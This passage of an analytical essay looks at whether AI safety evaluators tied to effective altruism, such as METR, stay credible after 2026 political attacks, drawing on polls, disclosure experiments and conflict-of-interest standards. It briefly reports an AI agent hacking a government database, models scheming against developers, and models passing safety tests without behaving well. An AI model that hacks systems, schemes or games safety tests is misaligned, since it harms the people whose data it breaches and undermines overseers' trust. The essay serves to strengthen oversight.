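There is one report of the movement's standing after the attacks. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026), the philosopher Peter Singer wrote that most people familiar with the movement's ideas support it, citing an *Economist* article from 1 October. This matches the earlier surveys, but Singer gives no figures and is not neutral, since his work helped inspire the movement. People who learned of the movement from its opponents may also not count as familiar with its ideas.

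### What the September polls measured

In the Politico poll, the most widely reported that month, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, add that 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters thought this was "almost certain to happen".

Nolan and Forlini suggest that hostility to AI grew after the administration began its campaign, and cite the 63% in Politico's poll as evidence, but the dates don't fit. The president posted his repeated attacks on Monday 14 September, and Politico published the poll that Wednesday. Unless Politico did nearly all its interviews in those two days, most people answered before the attacks. They were more likely reacting to the AI companies' own warnings the week before.

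Earlier polls asked different questions. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct. The higher September figure doesn't show that fear more than doubled over the summer, because a voter who put the chance at 20% could reasonably have called extinction unlikely in June and a moderate risk in September.

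YouGov has asked a more consistent question. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. All of the growth was among liberals, as one would expect if conservatives were taking their view of AI from politicians who played down the danger. But other events over those three years could also have changed opinion, and the parties had moved apart well before officials began attacking effective altruism. In a Fox News (2026) poll that April, 53% of Republicans had a favourable view of AI, while 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable one.

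Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, had a better chance of detecting any effect of the attacks. It found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI might threaten human survival. It also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in people's daily lives, little changed from when the same question was asked in March. These results show no sign that the administration had talked many people out of worrying about AI.

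### Believing executives without trusting them

Hashim and colleagues also cite a poll in which 60% of the electorate, and 65% of swing voters, thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers". But a Quinnipiac poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot.

These results are compatible. A person can distrust executives in general and still believe them when they say their own product is dangerous, just as the students in Walster's experiment believed a criminal who argued for tougher law enforcement. Critics tried to attribute a selfish motive to the executives by calling the warnings a trick to win favourable regulation, but most voters apparently didn't accept that accusation or hadn't heard it.

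Neither result measures what people think of evaluators. Someone can believe Amodei's warnings that AI is dangerous without believing that METR can tell which models are dangerous, and people who have never heard of METR can't have lost trust in it.

Quinnipiac came closest to the subject of oversight when it asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. It found 86% in favour and 9% against. But Quinnipiac didn't specify who would write the standards or test the models, so supporters of METR, supporters of Accenture and a senator who thought neither was independent could all cite the result.

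### The incidents got in the way

The attacks on effective altruism also came during an alarming few weeks. Singer mentions an OpenAI agent's hack of an Australian government health database, which made the news on 23 September. People were also still learning details of the attack on Hugging Face. Hashim and colleagues report that security researchers had used Claude to break into OpenAI.

Incidents like these would tend to make people more worried about AI, while the attacks on effective altruism would tend to make some of them less worried. If both happened at once, a poll could show no change even though each had a large effect. A rise in concern after the attacks also wouldn't show that the attacks had backfired, because the incidents could have caused it.

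A survey experiment could separate the two. Every participant would read the same finding, for example that an AI model broke into a server during a test and isn't ready for release. The researchers would decide at random who was supposed to have made the finding:

- an evaluator described only as a nonprofit
- a nonprofit with donors and former colleagues in a charitable movement, which the text describes but doesn't name
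- the same nonprofit, with the movement named as effective altruism
- a consulting firm that the AI company pays

Participants would then judge how likely the model was to be dangerous and whether the evaluator should have a say over its release. Everyone would have lived through the same incidents, so those couldn't explain a difference between the groups. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether the name does harm beyond the ties themselves.

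Two additions would make the study more useful. Some participants should read that the model is safe, because people who think effective altruists are alarmists can be expected to discount only the warning. Some should also first read an official's attack on the movement, which would directly test the campaign's effect.

The experiment would need around 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.15 standard deviations, about what the mild activist lost in Thürmer's first experiment. Detecting a loss of that size among Republicans would take around 700 Republicans in each group. A couple of dozen people in each group would be enough to detect an effect as large as the one *Nature*'s endorsement had on Trump supporters.

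### Republicans who broke with the White House

Some Republicans in close races departed from the president's message within days. Hashim and colleagues quote Senator Susan Collins of Maine, who wanted to balance AI's promise against its risks, and Senate candidate Mike Rogers, who said "we must slow down development of AI". Even Vice President JD Vance was gentler than Trump. He told companies to stop if they were building Frankenstein, though he didn't want them asking the government for regulation.

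These politicians had good electoral reasons. In a May poll by Politico (2026), only 13% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI, while about three in four wanted strict regulation or at least broad principles for companies. Before the September attacks, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

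But none of these Republicans was defending effective altruism or any evaluator with ties to it. Rogers could want slower AI development and still think METR was the wrong organisation to check it. His statement is evidence that the attacks did not make concern about AI unacceptable in his party, but it doesn't show whether they damaged METR.

Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and "a comprehensive testing regime", according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Any law that creates such a regime has to define who may do the testing, and that definition could matter more to METR than anything officials post online. A rule against evaluators who take money from AI companies would exclude Accenture from testing Anthropic's models, but would probably leave METR eligible unless free tokens counted as money. A rule against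 evaluators whose donors or staff belong to a particular movement would exclude METR and leave Accenture eligible, and would be as lopsided as Pruitt's ban on EPA grant holders.

Politicians and officials who objected to particular AI overseers mostly gave more ordinary reasons, such as grants awarded without competition, unpublished test results or closeness to the leading AI companies. This is some evidence that movement ties haven't been decisive in Washington, but public complaints don't capture every objection. A committee's staff can leave an evaluator off a witness list without saying why, and a senator who finds a group embarrassing can ignore its calls. The experiment could be repeated with congressional staff, but there are far fewer of them to recruit. With 100 in each group, it would reliably detect only a loss of about 0.4 standard deviations or larger.

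### From an obscure label to a partisan one

Until 2026, calling someone an effective altruist could hurt them only among people who knew what the term meant. That small group included government scientists, technology investors and the OpenAI executives who worried about the label in 2023, when almost no voters could have defined it. Even an obscure label can harm an overseer, because the people who decide whether to hire, fund or listen to overseers are far more likely than the public to know it.

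The same people also know enough to disregard it. An executive who has worked with METR can judge its reports and has probably known about its donors for years. Hearing about the donors again shouldn't change the executive's view much, just as *Nature*'s endorsement changed little for readers who had expected it.

A partisan label works even on people who know none of this. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes how the president put fears about AI on the same list of hoaxes as climate change and the Russia investigation, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. A Trump supporter who hears that needn't learn anything about longtermism or malaria nets, only that effective altruists are on the other side.

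The label hadn't become fully partisan by the end of 2026, as the movement also had critics on the left and in business. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) accuses it of spending a growing share of its money on its own members. It also notes that Manifund, a fundraising body linked to the movement, had hired Caroline Ellison, who was convicted of fraud after running Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Scharpf's Fortune article, *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (2026), points out that effective altruists didn't invent cost-effective charity. Neither complaint would make a reader more loyal to the president, and neither concerns the quality of METR's tests.

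If "effective altruist" becomes a partisan label, the public could still support oversight but divide by party over which overseers to trust. A Republican senator could vote for compulsory testing, as most Republican voters might like, but insist that nobody linked to effective altruism carry it out. The attacks would then have changed who does the oversight without stopping it.

This is easier because voters give AI low priority. Only 6% of voters in Jain's survey named it as one of their top two issues, and Hashim and colleagues report that it ranked 22nd in September. A senator would probably lose few votes by ignoring the 86% who want independent standards, and almost none by quietly excluding METR.

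Democrats could make METR's position worse by defending it. If they praised its reports mainly because the president's allies attacked them, Republicans would have another reason to treat METR as a Democratic organisation. The FTC had a similar problem in 1980, when support from consumer groups helped to save it but also made it look more like a consumer group.

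## What can an affiliated overseer do to be believed?

An overseer can decide what to tell people about its ties, who works on each assessment and, within limits, how much evidence to publish, though it can't stop politicians from attacking it or praising it for the wrong reasons.

### Disclosing the tie

A reader who knows which way a source may be biased can correct for it, as people could with the seller's friend in the used-car experiment. This works only if the source doesn't become more biased after disclosing the tie and readers correct by roughly the right amount. Experiments give some reason to doubt both conditions.

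Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore ran the best-known experiment on disclosing conflicts of interest, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students acting as advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested values to other students, who saw the jars only briefly and from a distance before guessing. The guessers earned more for being accurate. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, but others earned more when it was high.

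Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $16 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested about $20, and those who knew their conflict had been disclosed to the guessers suggested about $24. The guessers discounted the disclosed advice more, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions, so disclosure made their guesses worse. They guessed about $18 on average, compared with $17 when the conflict was hidden and $14 when there was none.

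Cain and colleagues thought the advisers might have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected. They may also have felt free to exaggerate because the other students had been warned. An evaluator who thinks politicians ignore half of what alarmed people tell them might well have either motive. But an evaluator that publishes its methods has more to lose by exaggerating than the advisers did, because they never had to defend their figures to anyone.

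Readers have trouble judging how much a source's ties should lower their trust in its work. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed 269 American doctors summaries of fictional drug trials, varying both the funder and the quality of the methods. Doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug when its maker had paid for the trial, even when the trial was among the most rigorous. Leslie John and colleagues (2019) later ran an experiment at a medical journal, in which peer reviewers who saw authors' conflicts of interest apparently ignored the information, rating the papers about the same as reviewers who didn't see it.

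Disclosing a conflict of interest can also pressure the listener to comply. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing it would look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. A senator reading a report alone probably won't feel it, but an Anthropic manager sitting across a table from an embedded evaluator might.

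The most encouraging result is that having to disclose a conflict of interest can lead advisers to avoid it. When Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, most of those who would have to disclose it declined. An evaluator that must publish its donors' names has a similar reason to refuse an embarrassing donation.

A useful disclosure includes figures that let readers judge how much an overseer depends on its donors. For example, Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Losing the Anthropic donors would therefore cost it about a third of its income. It would also help to know how many donors there were, since one person giving the whole 32% would have far more influence than 40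 people giving 0.8% each.

### Stepping aside or selling up

An overseer can keep a tie out of a decision through recusal or divestment, so that readers don't have to allow for it. METR says it uses recusal and similar safeguards to reduce conflicts of interest where it can, and discloses the rest in its reports on companies.

METR uses a test, quoted by Bak-Coleman, to decide which conflicts of interest matter. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict that people working on an assessment have, and what those people contributed. They then imagine publishing this and ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

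This test is sensible because it depends on what an outsider would think and doesn't require anyone to admit bias. It also accounts for the person's role. Someone who discussed a job with Anthropic and then fixed the report's charts is a smaller problem than someone who discussed a job and wrote the conclusions. In the real case, METR had an unconflicted colleague check the person's work, which fits the test fairly well.

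METR's staff have to guess the outsider's answer, and they may guess wrong. Somebody who has worked around effective altruists for ten years may think a former job at Coefficient Giving is too ordinary to mention, while a Republican senator's aide may think it the most important fact in the report. Both could be reasonable and unaffiliated with METR. METR could find out what outsiders think by having somebody else choose a group of them and showing that group the written details without names. That would be cheaper than hiring the accounting firm Gyges wanted, and it would protect staff who don't want to publish whom they have dated.

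Recusal also works well for one person's conflict of interest, such as a marriage or a job offer, but poorly against the charge that a whole team is an "ideological monoculture". If one member of a team of six is married to an executive at the company, the other five can do the work. But if all six came through the same movement, there is nobody to hand the work to, and a colleague who checks it will share the same assumptions.

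Divestment, like Hendrycks's in California, has a similar limit, because it deals only with money.

Evaluators disagree about which money to refuse. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, asks the companies it tests to pay a market rate. It defends this in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) by saying that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in more established industries.

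| Evaluator | What it accepts | What it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Free tokens from AI companies | Cash from AI companies, and donations from employees of the leading ones |
| Transluce | Donations from AI companies' employees, and payment from companies if disclosed | Money that gives a funder editorial control |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees from the companies it tests | Fees that depend on the result, and other grants or investments from those companies |

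Transluce and Apollo Research both recuse staff who have a financial interest in the company under evaluation, though Transluce specifies a "significant" interest. None of the refusals in the table concerns movement money. METR lists pooled funds from Longview Philanthropy among its supporters, and Longview is one of the funders that critics complain about. The recusal rules and refusals mainly protect evaluators from the companies' influence, so an official who thinks METR is a branch of effective altruism will find little in them to change his mind.

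*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) covers financial independence and political and ideological conflicts under separate headings. That seems right, since their remedies have little in common.

### Rules that evaluators share

When an evaluator writes its own conflict-of-interest policy, readers may suspect it of writing a lenient one. A common standard should reduce that suspicion, and it lets readers compare evaluators without studying a different policy for each.

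The AI Evaluator Forum published its standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded the forum and chairs it. The standard sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in. The company that supplies the AI system must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy and clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation.

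The forum followed this with an open letter on evaluators who work inside companies. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent, control their own text and disclose conflicts. AI companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them or make payment depend on the findings.
- Companies should use several evaluators with different views and expertise, and let them publish their disagreements.
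- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, with only time-limited redactions for a few purposes, such as security and privacy.
- Companies should not be able to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such conclusions.
- Evaluators should have the same access as a company's own senior risk staff.

More than 200 people have signed, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who is very worried about advanced AI, and Arvind Narayanan and Joy Buolamwini, who are better known for work on the flaws of current AI systems. This range of signatories makes it hard to dismiss the conditions as one movement's demands, although several evaluators with movement ties signed too.

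The letter appeared on 18 September, the same day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture. Accenture would have trouble meeting the condition about other business, while METR would meet it more easily. A standard can therefore help an affiliated evaluator by revealing its rivals' conflicts of interest, but only if customers and governments heed the standard.

### Five holes in AEF-1

After Bak-Coleman criticised the forum's members in November, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) complains that AEF-1's 19 pages ignore the large literature on conflicts of interest, and that medical journal editors manage with about one page. The length comparison is a little unfair, because AEF-1 covers the conduct of a whole evaluation, but his more specific objections are better.

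He is right about past jobs. The checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", so a person who left such a job last month, or who has an offer of one, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts arguably covers recent jobs and offers, but it doesn't always get them disclosed. METR disclosed the job discussion at Anthropic even though it had correctly answered "no" to the question about simultaneous employment. However, Bak-Coleman found that another METR researcher had recently left OpenAI and then worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI, and the report's checklist didn't mention that job. Adding a question about the past four years would take almost no effort, and people are more likely to disclose what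 a form asks about directly.

Bak-Coleman imagines a man who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves the company, and sets up an evaluator with money from their father's charity. The father has also invested in the company. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says no specific question on the checklist would catch any of this. The standard mentions shares held by a spouse, partner or dependant, and a sister is normally none of these. The general duty should still require the man to disclose the arrangement, since hardly anyone would call it irrelevant. That duty helps less with ordinary friendships, because each evaluator has to decide when a friendship becomes a conflict of interest.

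An evaluator's dependence on future access is harder to fix. It may go easy on a company because it wants to be invited back, and AEF-1's rule against "organizational or financial control" doesn't obviously cover that. Disclosure wouldn't remove the temptation, and readers can already guess that every evaluator has it. The forum's best answer is the letter's condition against retaliation, but a company can decline to renew an agreement and give some other reason, so evaluators need either a long contract or a law to protect their access.

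Bak-Coleman also objects that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The rule on control applies to the company that supplies the system, so it doesn't cover a donor who owns some of that company's shares. Again, an evaluator that knew about the shares could disclose them under the general duty.

The evaluators' own policies don't close this gap. Transluce reports money from AI companies and from people who worked for one when they donated. METR refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. Neither rule covers an outside investor like Moskovitz or an employee who resigns before donating. This will matter more if Anthropic's sale of shares makes many former employees rich. Evaluators could ask every large donor to declare holdings in AI companies above some amount, and publish the answers.

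The fifth gap in AEF-1 is that it doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the competitor holds in it. Goodfire became an embedded assessor for OpenAI in November 2026, a year after OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had invested in it. There is no evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A reasonable model would be American heart specialists' rules for writing medical guidelines, which let a panellist with ties to a competing company join the discussion but not vote on the relevant recommendations.

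Most of these gaps are easy to fix, and some were to be expected in a standard only a year old. The larger weakness is that evaluators wrote the rules and fill in the checklist themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that companies would no longer choose their own evaluators. California has taken some steps in this direction. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed one law on standards for organisations that verify AI systems and another creating a registry of evaluators, according to Johnson's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

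### Putting the sceptics on the panel

A mixed panel can address the complaint that recusal leaves unresolved, because it includes people who don't share the movement's assumptions. US law already requires something like this of government advisory committees.

The most ambitious attempt in AI is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has warned publicly about catastrophic risks from AI. Nearly 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, in January 2025, including an advisory panel with nominees from 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The panel commented on drafts, but Bengio and the writers had the final say. A second edition followed in February 2026.

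The arrangement makes it hard to call the report an effective altruist document, since China, India and Saudi Arabia all nominated someone. It also gives governments that distrust one another a shared summary of the evidence. But because the nominees represent governments rather than schools of thought, 30 countries could in principle send 30 people who trained in the same few departments and agree about nearly everything.

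Who runs the work matters too. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) looks at joint testing of AI systems by several governments and argues that independence depends on who designs the tests and controls the computers, data, money and access to models. Kenya took part in one such exercise, but its access came through the exercise, and the public record doesn't show how long that access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it. A participant in that position adds its name to the report without being able to check much. The paper suggests letting each participant lead at least one area of testing and giving it direct access to the models.

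Balance can also make a finding less clear. The 2025 report said that some experts thought a loss of human control over AI implausible, others thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This describes the field honestly, but it doesn't tell a minister what to do.

Suppose ten panellists estimate the chance that a model will cause serious harm, and five say 1% while five say 20%. The panel should publish both estimates and say which piece of evidence divides the two groups, so that somebody can collect more of it. A joint statement that serious harm is "possible" would be nearly useless, and none of the panellists believes the average, 10.5%.

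Balancing sceptics and alarmists is easier on a panel that only reviews research. The International AI Safety Report doesn't recommend particular policies or decide whether a company may release a model. A panel that decided on releases would have to say yes or no, and its sceptics and alarmists would have to vote. The forum's letter offers a simpler alternative, in which evaluators with different outlooks work separately and publish where they disagree. When they agree, a reader can be fairly sure that nobody bargained over the wording.

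There is little direct evidence on how much trust a mixed panel gains. The experiments on agreement between people who are unlike each other suggest it should gain some, as long as the audience knows the members disagree about other things.

### Denying the label

Anthropic's leaders have tried to distance themselves from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined Anthropic early and helps shape Claude's character, said that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has told interviewers that he isn't a member of the movement.

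Curi and Caputo report these denials alongside the White House memo that named both Amodeis as builders of the movement's network. The denials evidently didn't stop the memo's author from making that claim. They may have persuaded other people, but nobody seems to have measured this.

All three statements could be true, and people are entitled to describe their own beliefs. It would also be unfair to treat every denial as proof of guilt, since nothing an innocent person said could then help them.

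A denial of membership answers a narrower question than most listeners are asking. Someone who hears "I don't identify with that terminology" may think there is no connection. If they later learn that Daniela Amodei's husband used to run the movement's largest funder, the earlier answer will sound evasive, even though the marriage was never a secret. OpenAI's spokesman created the same problem in 2023 by denying that any director was an effective altruist. A denial makes the tie more surprising when it comes out, and the *Nature* experiment suggested that people lose more trust over ties that surprise them.

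A fuller answer would name the connections before denying the rest. An executive could say that her husband led Open Philanthropy and that some early investors and colleagues belonged to the movement, but that she has never considered herself an effective altruist and none of these people can overrule her on safety. Opponents would quote what she said about the connections, but they already know about them, and she would no longer look as if she were hiding them.

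Distancing from a movement is more convincing when the overseer gives something up. An evaluator that replaces a movement funder with an unrelated one has changed its incentives, and outsiders can confirm the switch from its accounts. It may also lose supporters, and staff who joined because of the movement could reasonably wonder what else their employer would disown under pressure.

### Showing the evidence

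The remaining response is to make the overseer's opinion matter less. Cotra (2026) argues for this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She works at METR but is writing for herself.

Cotra thinks it is premature to talk about "auditing" AI companies. An auditor needs a precise claim and an agreed way to check it, but companies' public safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute. There is also no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on a test of good behaviour may only have learned to pass the test. If an evaluator looked around a company and called its practices adequate, the industry could not turn that judgement into a technical standard, because nobody else would know what "adequate" meant.

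She therefore wants outside investigators to behave more like scientists by looking for new evidence about the risk and publishing as much of it as they can. Companies could then copy one another's methods and find out whether they work. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from fast development, could join the debate about standards. Published methods would also make it easier for everyone to spot evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly to the company that hosts them.

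For an affiliated overseer, the last benefit is the most important. Cotra accepts that readers will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie outright, but she doesn't want readers to have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions. In the terms of the 1978 experiment, publishing the evidence is a remedy for knowledge bias, the bias METR's critics mostly allege. It is less effective against reporting bias, because a dishonest evaluator could publish false evidence.

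Not everyone agrees that verification should wait. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published five days after Cotra's essay, proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims and report the results publicly. The two approaches could work together, because a company that has to state its claims precisely enough for Apollo to test would be fixing one of the problems Cotra describes. But if companies write the claims, they also decide what the evaluators look at, whereas an open investigation may find a danger no company thought to mention.

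Publishing everything is impossible. Cotra admits that METR and Redwood described their methods in the Hugging Face investigation but didn't release their prompts or code. Anthropic argues that some safety information would help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Either reason can be genuine, but a company could also use it to hide something embarrassing.

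The November assessment of Anthropic shows how much harder secrecy can make it to check an overseer's conclusions. METR said that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so the public had to rely on METR's judgment about what it meant. Redacting evidence with only one sensible interpretation would have been much less of a problem, because readers would have had to trust only that METR had reported it honestly.

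Two changes would help. The forum's letter would allow redactions only for a limited time, and many commercial secrets in AI are worth little after a year or two. An evaluator whose critics can read the full evidence in 2028 has a good reason to interpret it carefully in 2026. The company could also give the unredacted evidence to a second reader who has no ties to the movement and doubts the evaluator's conclusions. That reader could tell the public whether they would have interpreted the evidence the same way, without revealing it.

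Control over the evaluator's working papers also matters. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a developer with too much control over evaluators' access, notes or records could damage an assessment's independence or its credibility. A second reader is of little use if the company has already chosen which notes to keep.

### What would strict exclusion cost?

Anyone who finds these remedies too weak could bar people with ties from the role. How damaging a ban would be depends on how many qualified people have ties. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit. Nobody has a good count, though, so the numbers here are invented.

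Suppose 100 people are qualified to evaluate the most advanced models. Forty have ties to effective altruism, 50 have ties to a leading AI company, and 25 have both.

| Rule | Evaluators left |
|---|---|
| Bar nobody | 100 |
| Bar movement ties | 60 |
| Bar company ties | 50 |
| Bar both | 35 |

The last figure depends on how many people have both kinds of tie. If nobody did, barring both groups would leave only 10 people. If everyone with a movement tie also had a company tie, it would leave 50. Strict exclusion therefore rules out the fewest people if the critics are right that the movement and the industry are closely entangled.

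Thirty-five people may not be enough. METR's team at Anthropic has six members, and teams of that size at five companies would need 30, leaving five people to work for governments, write standards and provide second opinions. The 35 would also have different skills. If only 20 of the original 100 knew how to test whether a model deceives its developers, and 15 of those had a tie of either kind, five such specialists would remain, one for each company.

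Exclusion would also change the mix of views among the evaluators. Suppose half of the original 100 think advanced AI could be catastrophic, including 35 of the 40 with movement ties. After a ban on movement ties, 15 of the remaining 60 would think so, or 25%. The ban would halve the share of worried evaluators without anyone showing that they were wrong. Some critics would welcome this, but the other side could fairly complain about how the evaluators were selected.

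Narrower rules would exclude far fewer people. If the 50 people with company ties were spread evenly over five companies, barring each person only from evaluating their own company would leave 90 available for any one company. That would still let people judge their former employer's rivals, so a cautious rule-maker might prefer to bar everyone with recent ties to any company. If 20 of the 50 had cut their ties more than four years ago, a four-year limit would leave 70 people, compared with 50 if past ties of any age were barred.

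A cap makes more sense than a ban for movement ties, because a shared outlook is mainly a worry when everyone has it. Suppose the rule-maker bars all company ties, however old, but lets up to two members of each six-person team have movement ties. Of the 50 people left, 15 have movement ties and 35 don't. The five teams could take 10 people with movement ties and 20 without, which would leave 20 for other work instead of the five left if movement ties were banned too. Each team would have four members without movement ties, who could publish a dissent whenever they thought the other two were seeing danger that wasn't there.
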